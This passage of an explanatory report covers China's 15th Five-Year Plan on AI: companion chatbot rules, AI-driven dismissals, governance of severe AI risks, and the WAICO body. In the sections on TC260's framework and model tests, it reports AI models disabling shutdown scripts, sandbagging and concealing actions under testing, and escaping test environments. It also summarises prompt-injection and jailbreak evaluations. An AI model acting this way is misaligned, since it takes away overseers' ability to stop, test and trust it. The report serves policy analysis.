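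The draft would have required a human employee to take over the conversation and contact a guardian or emergency contact if a user explicitly mentioned suicide or self-harm. Children would have needed a guardian's consent for emotional companionship, and guardians could have limited time and spending and blocked particular characters. The draft also banned simulating the relatives of elderly users. Services with at least a million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users would have needed a security assessment.

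The CAC revised the draft before issuing it, as the new definition shows, so these figures and procedures may not match the current law. They still show some of the practical difficulties that any version of the rules has to address.

Staffing is one difficulty. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. At that rate, a companion app with a million weekly users would have about 1,500 such users a week. The rate for a Chinese companion app could be quite different, but a small start-up would struggle to have trained staff ready at all hours. An untrained employee who interrupts the conversation could make things worse.

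A time limit is easy to check but measures dependence badly. Someone may spend three hours writing a story with a chatbot and suffer no harm, while another person talks to one for 20 minutes a night and has stopped seeing friends. To tell them apart, the provider has to analyse very private conversations. Dong and Wang argue that the final rules use too simple a standard to identify vulnerable people and should take mental state into account. A severely depressed 30-year-old may well need more protection than a healthy 70-year-old. But their proposal would require companies to collect or infer health information that some users would reasonably refuse to share.

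Protecting minors involves a similar trade-off, because a provider has to identify children before it can treat them differently. Identity checks strict enough to stop a teenager from using a parent's account also expose everyone's data. The Plan does not address this trade-off. Chapter 46 only calls for stronger online protection of minors and does not mention AI, although Box 10 encourages schools to use AI tutors. The more detailed duties come from the State Council's Regulations on the Protection of Minors in Cyberspace, in force since January 2024, which the companion rules cite.

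### Jobs

Chapter 13 calls for strengthening AI's job-creating effect (就业创造效应), and Box 10 calls for new forms of work that combine people and machines. The plan gives priority to using robots in jobs that are dangerous or short of workers. Chapter 41 is more cautious and calls on the government to respond to the effect of AI and other new technologies on employment. Box 18 commits the government to setting up a mechanism to survey and respond to AI's effect on jobs, with support for keeping jobs, retraining and finding new work.

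The commitment to "establish" this mechanism is fairly firm, but Box 18 does not specify who will run the survey, how often, or whether the public will see the results.

The Plan's indicators suggest that planners expect output per worker to grow faster than GDP. Since GDP equals output per worker multiplied by the number of workers, this can only happen if the number of workers falls. In 2025 GDP grew by 5 percent and output per worker by 6.1 percent, which implies that employment fell by about 1 percent. Most of this fall could come from an ageing population, in which case AI would be filling in for retirees. But an employer short of nurses gains little from software that replaces accountants, and a 45-year-old accountant cannot easily become a nurse.

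The Plan's main warning sign is the urban unemployment rate, which was 5.2 percent in 2025 and should stay below 5.5 percent. This is only an expected indicator, and it would not capture all the harm to workers, because people who retire early or accept lower pay do not count as unemployed.

Chapter 41 also calls for improving how officials assess the employment effects of major policies and projects. The Plan does not require such an assessment for AI Plus, though it would be an obvious candidate. In January 2026 the Ministry of Human Resources and Social Security announced that it would issue a policy document on AI and employment. The document could direct money to retraining and specify what local governments should monitor, but a policy document would not by itself give a dismissed worker a claim against an employer.

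#### What studies have found

The best evidence on automation in China concerns industrial robots. In *How Do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (2022), the economists Osea Giuntella, Yi Lu and Tianyi Wang followed Chinese households over several years and compared people with more and less exposure to robots. A one-standard-deviation increase in exposure, a fairly large difference between workers, reduced employment by 7.5 percent and hourly earnings by 9 percent. Those who kept working put in 14 percent more hours. Exposed workers were also more likely to take technical training and to retire early, so the unemployment rate alone would have understated the effect.

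The losses from robots fell mostly on less educated workers, but chatbots and agents built on language models can do parts of many office jobs. Zhang Dandan, an economist at Peking University, and her colleagues studied more than a million online job advertisements from 2018 to 2024. They found that demand for workers fell in the occupations that language models could affect most, such as accounting, editing, sales and programming.

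This is consistent with AI reducing the number of openings, but it is weaker evidence than the robot study. Advertisements measure hiring rather than employment. China's property slump and its crackdown on technology companies also reduced hiring in those years, which could explain the loss of programming jobs. The period also ended before capable AI agents came into wide use, so the results may be a poor guide to AI's effects now.

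The survey promised in Box 18 could answer the question better if it recorded when each company adopted AI and then tracked its workers' jobs, pay and hours. The state already holds social insurance records that would show when people lose or change jobs. Just asking managers whether AI had caused layoffs would be much less useful, because they have legal reasons to give a different explanation.

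#### Can a company dismiss someone because of AI?

The Labour Contract Law has no clause on AI. Employers who replace a worker with software often rely on Article 40, which allows dismissal when a major change in "objective circumstances" makes the contract impossible to perform and the two sides cannot agree on new terms. The employer must give 30 days' notice or an extra month's pay, plus severance of roughly one month's pay for each year of service. If the dismissal is unlawful, the worker can ask for the job back or for double the severance.

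In December 2025, Beijing's labour authorities published a model case about Liu, who had collected map data by hand. His company switched to automated collection with AI, closed his department and dismissed him under Article 40. The arbitrators ruled for Liu because the company had chosen to adopt AI to compete. This was not an outside event like a natural disaster or a change in the law, so the company could not make him bear the consequences. It should first have tried to agree on a new contract, retrain him or find him another post.

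Hangzhou's intermediate court publicised a similar ruling in spring 2026. A technology company had offered a different job to an employee who checked the quality of AI output. The new job would have cut his pay from 25,000 yuan a month to 15,000, and the company dismissed him when he refused it. The court found the dismissal unlawful. An employer therefore has to offer reasonable terms, and a large pay cut may not qualify.

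Companies in China can still replace workers with AI after such rulings, although some foreign headlines reported a ban. Model cases guide other arbitrators and judges but do not bind them. A company can also let contracts expire, stop hiring or pay people to leave. Article 41 of the same law lists "major technological innovation" among the grounds for mass layoffs, if job cuts are still necessary after the employer has tried to change the contracts. The employer must consult the union or staff and report its plan to the labour authorities. The rulings make careless dismissals more expensive and give workers more bargaining power.

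### What a person can enforce

The Plan's own clauses on ethics, minors and jobs create tasks for officials. The table compares them with rules that people can use themselves.

| Provision | Who has to act | What an individual can do |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical guidelines in Chapter 14 | Officials | Nothing directly |
| Ethics review measures | Developers and their committees | Report a violation |
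| Companion AI rules | Service providers | Report a violation; sue under other laws if harmed |
| Personal Information Protection Law | Anyone who handles personal data | Demand access or deletion, and sue if refused |
| Chapter 41 and Box 18 | Officials | Use any training or support they fund |
| Labour Contract Law | Employers | Go to arbitration, then to court |

The Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 is probably the most useful of these for users. If a companion app leaked someone's intimate conversations, the provider would have to prove that it was not at fault. But in the Hangzhou case about a chatbot's false answer, the user had to prove that the company was at fault. A family that blamed a companion app for a relative's self-harm would usually have to do the same. A breach of the CAC's companion rules could help them prove fault, but they would still have to show that the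 breach contributed to the harm.

Article 24 of that law also applies at work. When an automated decision has a major effect on someone's rights, that person can ask for an explanation and refuse a decision made by software alone. If a scoring system marked an employee for dismissal, the employee could use Article 24 to demand that a manager review the case. The article would not help Liu, because his company had abolished his whole department.

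Delivery riders and other platform workers have weaker protection. Many have no employment contract, so they cannot use the rules on dismissal if an app stops sending them orders. The CAC's rules on recommendation algorithms require platforms to protect workers' pay and rest when they design dispatch systems, but leave enforcement mainly to regulators. Chapter 41 promises better protection for people in flexible work and fair labour rules on platforms. To make these promises enforceable, legislators would have to give riders their own legal claim, such as a right to challenge a suspended account before a labour arbitrator.

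## How does the plan deal with severe AI risks?

The Plan does not mention AI-assisted weapons, major cyberattacks or loss of human control over AI. It calls for managing risks throughout an AI system's life, with monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Officials describe these severe risks elsewhere, mainly in a voluntary framework that TC260, the standards committee under the CAC, has revised every September since 2024. China's binding AI rules still do not require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities, although a mandatory safety standard for AI agents is in preparation.

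### One general sentence and three named harms

Chapter 14 covers severe AI risks in one sentence. In the gazette's Chinese text, the first half is a weak commitment to "promote the establishment of" lifecycle risk management. The second half is a firmer commitment to improve a system for safety monitoring, risk warning and emergency response. China already has emergency plans and reporting rules for cyberattacks, data leaks and network failures, and officials could extend these to AI.

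The plan lists data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches as practices to crack down on "according to law". In all three, a person or company misuses technology, and the authorities can already punish them. But if a model hides its abilities from testers, nobody may have broken a law. Box 8 of the plan also calls for research on AI safety technology and explainable algorithms, but sets no budget or deadline.

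### What officials said in March 2026

The NDRC's report to the legislature that month called for faster work on a framework to prevent and control AI safety risks. A year earlier, the commission had asked only that AI developers and users consider safety and ethics, according to *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan*. The change was meaningful because the NDRC coordinates the Plan's execution, though the newsletter mentions no list of risks or deadline.

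Li Lecheng, the industry minister, chose to "especially emphasise" safety and said that AI must be "used by, serve, and remain under the control of people".

Members of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets alongside the NPC, were more specific. Qi Xiangdong, chairman of the cybersecurity company Qi-Anxin, warned that AI with "superhuman" abilities and wide permissions could escape human control and make cyberattacks much easier. Zhou Hongyi, founder of the security company 360, warned of "hacker agents". Zong Qiang of China Telecom, an NPC delegate, said that AI-written malicious code and live voice deepfakes were pushing the success rate of fraud close to 100 percent, a figure that is hard to believe for fraud in general.

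All three wanted more use of AI in cyber defence. Qi and Zhou run companies that sell such defences, so they have a commercial reason to raise the alarm, but later events in 2026 gave their warnings some support.

Miao Wei, a former industry minister, made the most practical proposal. In a People's Daily article, he called for several departments to run a joint system for AI emergencies, with regular drills. A drill could test, for example, whether the CAC, the police and a cloud company can agree within an hour on who may switch off an agent that is attacking a power grid.

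### The AI Safety Governance Framework

TC260 published the first AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2024. According to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, the second version, published on 15 September 2025, kept the structure but refined the risk classes and added principles for grading them. Version 3.0 followed on 14 September 2026, six months after the Plan's adoption. 新华网's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that TC260 drafted it under the CAC's guidance with state institutes, researchers and companies.

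Each version of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* lists risks, pairs them with technical countermeasures and adds policy measures. Version 3.0 (2026) has three classes of risk.

| Class | Where the danger comes from | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Inherent | Flaws in models, algorithms, data or computing systems | A model deceives its testers; an attacker poisons training data |
| Application | The use of AI, including by agents acting alone | An agent exceeds its permissions; a surgical robot injures a patient |
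| Derivative | Wider effects on society | Damage to social structures or the environment; AI escapes human control |

The classes overlap because TC260 puts escape from human control in the third class, while much of the behaviour that could lead to it is in the first two.

#### Weapons

Version 2.0 covers "loss of control" over knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that this knowledge reaches people who should not have it. *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) describes this as perhaps the Chinese government's most detailed acknowledgement that AI models are trained on knowledge with both civilian and military uses.

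TC260 was particularly worried that extremists could get such knowledge through retrieval-augmented generation, in which a model looks up outside documents and uses them in its answer. One proposed countermeasure was to keep sensitive material on weapons out of the training data. This would help prevent a model from memorising a dangerous method, but would do much less to stop it from looking one up. Developers would also need to filter what the model retrieves and test whether it can guide a beginner through the difficult steps.

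#### Loss of control

Version 2.0 also added preventing loss of control as a principle of governance. Under it, humans were to make the final decision at critical stages, and developers were to consider circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. In a commentary for the CAC's website quoted by China Daily, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory called the shift from preventing risks to keeping technology under human control a "major leap".

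Version 3.0 is more concrete about why people might need them. A boxed section describes reports of models that edited or disabled a shutdown script to continue a task. Other models reportedly recognised that they were being tested and deliberately performed worse or concealed what they had done. Some broke out of the test environment and into real outside systems to raise their scores. TC260 does not name the models, but the last example fits the attack by OpenAI agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, which the evaluator METR investigated.

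One-click control, as in the shutdown example, works only if the model cannot alter the switch and somebody notices the problem in time to press it. The switch therefore has to sit outside the systems the model can reach.

In the preface, TC260 sees signs that AI is speeding up its own development through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better ones. It wants people to monitor whether progress will outpace human foresight and control, and calls for research towards agreed rules on "catastrophic" AI risks (灾难性风险).

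#### Cyberattacks

TC260 distinguishes criminals who use AI from AI agents that attack without being told to. In the first case, an attacker with little skill can give the AI instructions in ordinary language, and defences that look for known patterns may fail because AI can vary its methods. In the second, an agent breaks rules to complete a legitimate task and attacks another system in the process. TC260 says that in severe cases this could cause a large cybersecurity incident without warning.

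A filter that rejects malicious requests would not stop the second kind of attack, because the original request may be harmless. The developer has to monitor the agent and restrict which networks and tools it can use. Version 3.0 therefore treats agents as a separate category and has an appendix on managing their risks.

#### Open models

The Plan supports open-source AI without attaching a safety condition. TC260 was more critical in the 2025 version of its framework, warning that flaws in an open base model could spread to every product built on it, and that open models would make it easier for criminals to train malicious ones. It proposed stronger assessment of how flaws spread, a remedy Sheehan and Singer found unsatisfying.

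In 2026 TC260 added that users can remove, weaken or bypass an open model's safety mechanisms, and that its developer cannot repair every copy. It also criticised closed models because a single company designs their safeguards and outsiders can hardly check them. Both criticisms are fair, but the problem with closed models is easier to fix, because a regulator could order a company to let inspectors examine its model.

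#### Grading

TC260 grades risks by how the AI is used, how capable it is and how widely people use it. The same model might need few controls when it summarises novels and strict ones when it operates a chemical plant. This approach would be a considerable improvement on the CAC's current filing criteria.

A model's grade depends on how officials combine the factors. An unreleased model that only 200 engineers use would score low on scale, even if it could carry out a serious cyberattack. If officials averaged the scores, they might give it a middling grade. For severe risks, it would be safer to let very high capability alone trigger strict controls.

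Sheehan and Singer describe the 2025 grading system as high-level and "a bit bureaucratic". Its drafters wanted regulators in each sector to adapt it. Ten days after its publication, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on classifying and grading risks.

### From guidance to a mandatory standard

The framework does not bind companies. China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) attributes version 3.0 to "the Chinese government", which makes it sound more authoritative than guidance from a standards committee. Wen Yuheng of the China University of Political Science and Law said in 杭州网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026) that regulators can use it as a yardstick when they supervise a company, and that following it may earn customers' trust. A Chinese company that depends on the CAC for its filing has good reason to take the framework seriously,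 but the CAC could not fine the company just for departing from it.

Sheehan and Singer compare version 2.0 to the voluntary AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, but they expect China to turn its guidance into binding standards much faster. Four months after the first version, TC260 had drafted a list of the standards needed to carry it out, and some of the standards on labelling AI content were in force by the following September.

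The most important step since the Plan's adoption is a project to develop a mandatory national standard, "Basic Security Requirements for Agent Applications" (智能体应用安全基本要求). 工业控制系统信息安全技术国家工程研究中心's *网信产业动态周报 第 30 期* (2026) reports that the national standards authority approved the project in July 2026 under the number 20263116-Q-252, in which "Q" marks the standard as mandatory. Under China's Standardisation Law, companies may not sell products or provide services that fail a mandatory standard.

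Approving a project only starts the drafting. The mandatory labelling standard took effect about a year after its public draft, so the agent standard could plausibly bind companies by the end of 2027. Its usefulness against severe risks will depend on its tests. Checking that an agent asks before it spends money would be useful, but a standard for severe risks would also need to test whether attackers can hijack the agent and whether it can escape its test environment or disable its shutdown controls. The standard's title refers to *applications*, so it may not cover a model that a developer uses only for its own research.

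Other new measures cover particular industries or harms. In June, the financial regulator issued guiding opinions on the safe development and use of AI in banking and insurance, according to Merits & Tree's monthly survey. The rules on companion chatbots bind companies, but they cover emotional dependence and similar harms to users.

### Emergency plans and incident reports

China's emergency law divides emergency management into prevention, warning, response and recovery. In February 2025 the party leadership and the State Council revised the national emergency plan and added AI to the risks that authorities should prepare for. The emergency plan assigns roles to governments but does not specify which model behaviour should trigger an alert.

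The most precise duties come from the CAC's measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, in force since 1 November 2025. The measures cover damage to networks, data or services from attacks, software faults or human error, so they apply whether or not AI was involved. Operators must report incidents in the top three of four severity levels. An incident reaches a level if it meets any of several criteria, including the two in this table.

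| Level | People whose personal data leaked | Direct economic loss |
|---|---|---|
| Relatively serious | At least 1 million | At least 5 million yuan |
| Major | At least 10 million | At least 20 million yuan |
| Especially major | At least 100 million | At least 100 million yuan |

Other criteria are how long important systems are down and how many people lose services. Operators of critical infrastructure, such as power grids, must report within one hour, central party and government bodies within two, and other operators within four. For incidents at the two highest levels, a provincial CAC office that receives a report must pass it to the national CAC within another hour. The operator has 30 days after dealing with the incident to submit a full analysis.

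If an AI agent broke into an online pharmacy and exposed the records of two million customers, the pharmacy would have to report the breach within four hours. But if the agent's developer found in its own tests that the model could break into pharmacies, the measures would not require a report, because no data would have leaked and nobody would have lost money. They also would not require a report if a model gave useful help with a biological weapon in a test or hid its abilities from its testers.

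This gap is serious because the warning signs are the most useful part. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as deaths, injuries or property losses on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. A rule that starts with measurable damage may alert the authorities too late to prevent a catastrophe. For early warning, the CAC would also need reports of dangerous test results and near misses, with some protection for the company's secrets.

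TC260 published a separate guide to emergency response for generative AI services in September 2025, but it is voluntary too. Miao's drills would be useful here because they would show where the plans fail before a real emergency.

### Who does the technical work

The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, describes itself as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes of Britain, the United States and other countries, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). Its Chinese name, which means "research network", is more accurate, since it links existing bodies such as Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. It has mainly represented China in international discussions and has no power to demand access to a company's model.

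State-backed institutes do much of the testing and standards work. The Shanghai AI Laboratory builds models and studies their risks. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), under the industry ministry, writes standards and runs industry tests. In its January 2026 report on AI safety governance, CAICT wrote that defences were still at an exploratory stage and that testing AI was becoming harder than testing ordinary networks.

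CAICT's earlier priorities were quite different from the new framework's. In a report summarised by the newsletter AI Safety in China, CAICT ranked risks by severity, likelihood and technological maturity. It rated data leaks from chatbots "medium" priority and loss of control "medium-low", because loss of control seemed unlikely in the near term, though very severe. CAICT still wanted long-term monitoring. The ranking was defensible when the evidence was mostly theoretical, but it is harder to defend after the incidents TC260 describes in version 3.0.

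The CAC's own specialists see gaps in testing. In 央广网's *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), Wang Zhiwei of the CAC's data and technology centre said that China urgently needed regular professional tests to detect poisoned training data and hidden backdoors in open-source components, and to measure the strength of safety guardrails. Li Yangchun of the China Academy of Cyberspace Studies described a system in which companies assess themselves, third parties verify the results and regulators make spot checks. This design is sensible if the third parties can examine the model itself and don't depend on the developer for income.

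### What developers have promised

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Huawei, Tencent and Zhipu, signed safety commitments organised by an industry alliance linked to CAICT. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models by trying to make them misbehave, protect data and infrastructure, and be more open about what their models can do. The commitments include no penalties and set no level of danger at which a company must stop.

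Some Western developers have published such thresholds in risk frameworks. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an American organisation that campaigns on AI risk, compared eight developers and found no public safety framework from the three Chinese ones, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). The American company xAI had committed to its models answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on biological and chemical weapons. That is a weak limit for information that could help someone kill many people, and xAI tests this with an internal benchmark, so outsiders cannot easily check the result.

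The institute counted only public documents, so the Chinese companies may have had internal rules. But regulators and customers can't rely much on an internal rule, especially if the company can change it when a competitor releases a stronger model. *网信产业动态周报 第 28 期* (2026) reports a newer pledge, a July 2026 self-discipline pact on personal information in agents, but it addresses privacy.

In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework as a model for developers. It covers misuse for cyberattacks and weapons, as well as loss of control. The framework sets "yellow lines", at which a developer should strengthen safeguards and control deployment, and "red lines", at which a developer should suspend development or deployment. The Plan has no such thresholds, and developers are not required to follow the framework.

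### What tests of Chinese models found

The laboratory applied this approach to recent Chinese and foreign models in a technical report, also from July 2025. It tested the models for seven dangers: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, manipulation of people, uncontrolled AI research, deception, self-replication and collusion between models. No model crossed a red line. Most crossed the yellow line for manipulation, but none did for cyberattacks or uncontrolled AI research. For biological and chemical weapons, the researchers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone.

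In September 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. In one test, evaluators gave agents ordinary tasks but hid malicious instructions in the material the agents had to read. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow those instructions as agents built on the American models. In simulations, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and ran malware.

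CAISI also tested the models with a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get past a model's safeguards. DeepSeek's R1-0528 then complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. Chinese filing rules require a model to refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions, but those questions differ from CAISI's, and a model that refuses them when asked directly may still answer when someone uses a jailbreak. A high score on the filing test is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe against a determined attacker.

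CAISI is part of the US government, which wants customers to prefer American AI, so its choice of comparisons deserves some suspicion. It also ran DeepSeek's downloaded weights without the filters that DeepSeek may use in its public service. This is a reasonable test for severe risks, since criminals can download the weights too.

Both evaluations are more than a year old and provide little evidence about the latest models. In July 2026, for instance, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Neither evaluation can show what that model could do if someone removed its safeguards.

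### Does the general wording matter?

*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* says the Plan's focus on general institutions is sensible for a document that has to stay relevant for five years. The speed of change since March supports this. Agents became a separate category in TC260's framework only in September, after the incidents that version 3.0 describes. A list of risks written in 2025 might well have missed agents, and the State Council would have needed the Standing Committee's approval to change the list.

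The plan's general wording has also left officials free to address severe risks. In July 2026 Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai that countries must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". MIRI, an American institute that campaigns against building superintelligent AI, quotes the speech in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). The memo is a selection of statements that suggest China is willing to cooperate, not a balanced survey. But Xi's call for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response also appears almost word for word among the principles of TC260's framework, and it closely matches Chapter 14.

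The Plan does not bind companies, so naming biological weapons in it would not have created a duty for developers. It could still have influenced officials, who are evaluated partly on progress under the Plan. A ministry can claim to have improved "risk warning" by building a better system for spotting deepfakes. That claim would be harder to make if the Plan had asked for tests of whether models help with weapons or cyberattacks.

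The lack of specific requirements is a more serious problem in the rules that have followed the plan. A developer in China can still train a highly capable model, use it internally and publish its weights without a legal duty to test whether it would help with weapons or resist shutdown. An ethics committee may have to review the project, but the ethics measures set no standard that a model must meet on these risks. The agent standard could change part of this, but it is still being drafted.

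Some Chinese scholars want firmer limits too. In *全球人工智能治理趋势*, a Fudan University report, Yao Xu and colleagues (2026) call for red lines against the systemic loss of control of highly autonomous systems and against AI attacks on critical infrastructure. They explain that governments hesitate because experts disagree on what would count as general AI, so waiting for proof of its arrival may mean acting too late, while acting early may restrict useful technology unnecessarily.

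Regulators can set limits without deciding whether a model is "general", because they can test for particular abilities. Specialists can measure whether a model helps a novice with a dangerous laboratory procedure, or whether an agent can break into a protected network. Such tests are imperfect, especially if models can recognise them, and the thresholds would need frequent revision. This is a good reason to put the tests in a technical standard instead of a five-year plan, but it does not explain why developers have no duty to run them.

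## How does the plan fit China's proposals for international AI governance?

The Plan's international clauses on AI repeat proposals China has made since 2023 for a governance framework open to all countries, help for developing countries, and a new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). By November 2026, WAICO had 38 founding members and China had become the first to ratify its founding agreement, though the organisation was not yet fully operating. China and the United States have also discussed AI at two summits, where officials announced more than the governments put in writing.

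### Three passages and their sources

Chapter 14 commits the government to "promote the establishment of" an AI governance framework in which many countries participate, and to support AI capacity building in the Global South, a loose term for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

Box 10 calls for promoting the creation of WAICO and for an AI cooperation platform for the Belt and Road, China's programme of investment and infrastructure abroad. It also calls for countries to write regulatory frameworks, technical standards and ethical norms together. Chapter 24, on foreign policy, calls for "Chinese proposals" (中国方案) for international rules in new fields, including AI and outer space.

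| Passage | Commitment | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Chapter 14, Section 3 | A governance framework with broad participation | Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 |
| Chapter 14, Section 3 | Capacity building in the Global South | UN General Assembly resolution, July 2024 |
| Box 10 | WAICO; shared regulation, standards and ethics | WAICO proposal and Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 |
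| Chapter 24, Section 1 | Chinese proposals for international rules | All of the above, and Xi Jinping's wider foreign policy |

Xi presented the 2023 Initiative at a Belt and Road forum in Beijing. It starts from the principle that all countries, whatever their size or social system, have an equal right to develop and use AI. It opposes technological barriers and exclusive groups, which in practice means US export controls and cooperation among US allies. It also supports talks within the UN on an international institution to govern AI.

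China drafted the 2024 resolution, which the General Assembly adopted without a vote and with US support. It encourages richer countries to help poorer ones with training, infrastructure and access to technology. The resolution is a recommendation, so no country has to provide this help.

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai on 26 July 2025 (China Daily, *China proposes global cooperation body on AI*, 2025). On the same day, China published its Action Plan, whose 13 points include data centres, open-source communities, technical standards and safety.

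Chapter 24 makes AI part of a larger effort to give China and other developing countries more say in international bodies. In June 2026 the government published a white paper on that theme. *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026), from Fudan University's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, reports that China was by then stepping up its preparations for WAICO.

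*AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* found no significant shift in China's approach to international governance, and the earlier documents support that conclusion. However, the plan's passages differ in ambition. Chapter 14 only calls on China to "actively participate" in governing AI, while the section of Chapter 24 that covers AI rules is about participating in and *leading* (引领) global economic governance.

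### What WAICO would do

According to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), WAICO is an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. Its task is to promote cooperation and help AI develop in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". RCC, a regional body of communications authorities, lists wider access to AI technologies and services among WAICO's goals in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026).

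Early descriptions of the practical work emphasised technology and training. Outlook Business' *What's 'World AI Cooperation Organization' Launched by China* lists training, research partnerships and the sharing of open-source models. China's statements in November 2026 also focused on practical partnerships and building capacity in the Global South, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026).

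#### Structure and voting

The agreement creates a Council that makes decisions and a Secretariat that carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, according to SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*.

According to Magliveras (2026), at least two-thirds of all members must attend a plenary session of the Council, and they must first try to reach consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority of those present and voting is enough.

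If all 38 founding members ratified the agreement, 26 would have to attend for the Council to decide anything. If exactly 26 came and all voted, 18 could adopt a decision, fewer than half the membership. No single country, including China, could block a decision. Magliveras expects the rules to cause some problems in the early stages. For example, small states may not send a delegation to every session, which could leave the Council without a quorum.

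China will probably gain more influence from hosting the Secretariat, and from any staff, money and technology it contributes, than from its vote. The chairperson's powers could matter too. According to Magliveras, the agreement gives no further details about them, so the Council will presumably define them in its rules of procedure.

The published descriptions of the agreement don't mention any power to inspect developers, license models or punish members. WAICO therefore looks very different from the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors visit nuclear sites. WAICO's standards and guidelines would take effect only if governments or companies adopted them.

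#### Members and status

Representatives of 29 countries, including Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan, Russia and Indonesia, signed the agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), which summarises a Caixin report, also names Brazil, Venezuela, Ethiopia and Cameroon, and the BRICS Africa Channel lists South Africa.

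Eight more countries signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). This brought the total to 37, and by November the official count was 38. The United States is not a member.

Many governments have so far chosen to observe rather than sign. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) reports that official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations attended the conference that week, more than three times the number of signatories.

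The NPC Standing Committee ratified the agreement at the session that ended on 6 November. Signing a treaty shows a government's support, but a treaty that requires ratification isn't binding on a country until the country ratifies it. China's Foreign Ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, described the vote as China taking the lead (Mchunu, 2026, *China Ratifies Its New World AI Cooperation Organization, With 38 Founding Members*). Guo also said China would work towards the organisation's physical operation, which suggests that much of it still had to be set up.

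The Plan's wording on WAICO is as weak as its wording on lifecycle risk management, since both use the verb "promote". But WAICO had a signed treaty within four months. Diplomats had been preparing it for a year, and they could start with willing countries and leave the hard decisions to later meetings. With a domestic system for managing AI risks, officials must settle the difficult details before companies can follow it.

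### WAICO and the United Nations

In August 2025, the UN set up two AI bodies, neither of which can make binding rules. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, who serve in a personal capacity and summarise the evidence on AI's risks, opportunities and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a meeting where governments and others discuss what to do, with sessions scheduled for Geneva in July 2026 and New York in 2027.

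China's Action Plan supports both bodies. Pandaily's *China Proposes "World AI Cooperation Organization" at WAIC 2025* reports that Chinese officials in 2025 called WAICO a "useful supplement" to the UN and said the UN should remain the main channel for AI governance. In principle, the three could divide the work, with the panel assessing evidence, the Dialogue bringing all countries together, and WAICO running training and technical projects.

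WAICO is outside the UN system, although the 2023 Initiative had supported talks within the UN on a new institution. Working outside the UN meant China did not need the agreement of all 193 members, but countries outside WAICO will have no vote on its standards. If WAICO's working groups write rules on the same subjects as the Dialogue or the established standards bodies, developing countries with few AI specialists will have to choose which meetings to attend.

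UN Secretary-General António Guterres attended the signing. In Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), he calls WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative and says every nation needs a seat at the table. His support gives WAICO some legitimacy, but WAICO is not a UN agency.

The US government has opposed giving international bodies a central role in AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI. In February 2026 the United States and Paraguay cast the only two votes against appointing the UN panel's members. China can therefore present itself as the stronger supporter of the UN while giving up little, since the UN bodies impose no duties on its companies.

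### The groups that China has not joined

China is outside several groups in which Western countries have shaped AI policy. It is not a member of the OECD, whose AI Principles many governments use, or of the Global Partnership on AI, which is now part of the OECD's work. Nor is it in the government network of AI safety institutes that the United States launched in 2024. SESEC, a project that follows Chinese standards for European standards organisations, describes WAICO as a developing-country counterpart to the Global Partnership.

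China has not signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law either, though it is open to countries outside Europe. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* shows that Canada and Japan signed in February 2025 and that the European Union ratified in May 2026. Parties must ensure that public authorities' use of AI respects human rights, and give people remedies when it does not. These duties would be awkward for China's government, which uses AI to censor the internet and monitor its critics.

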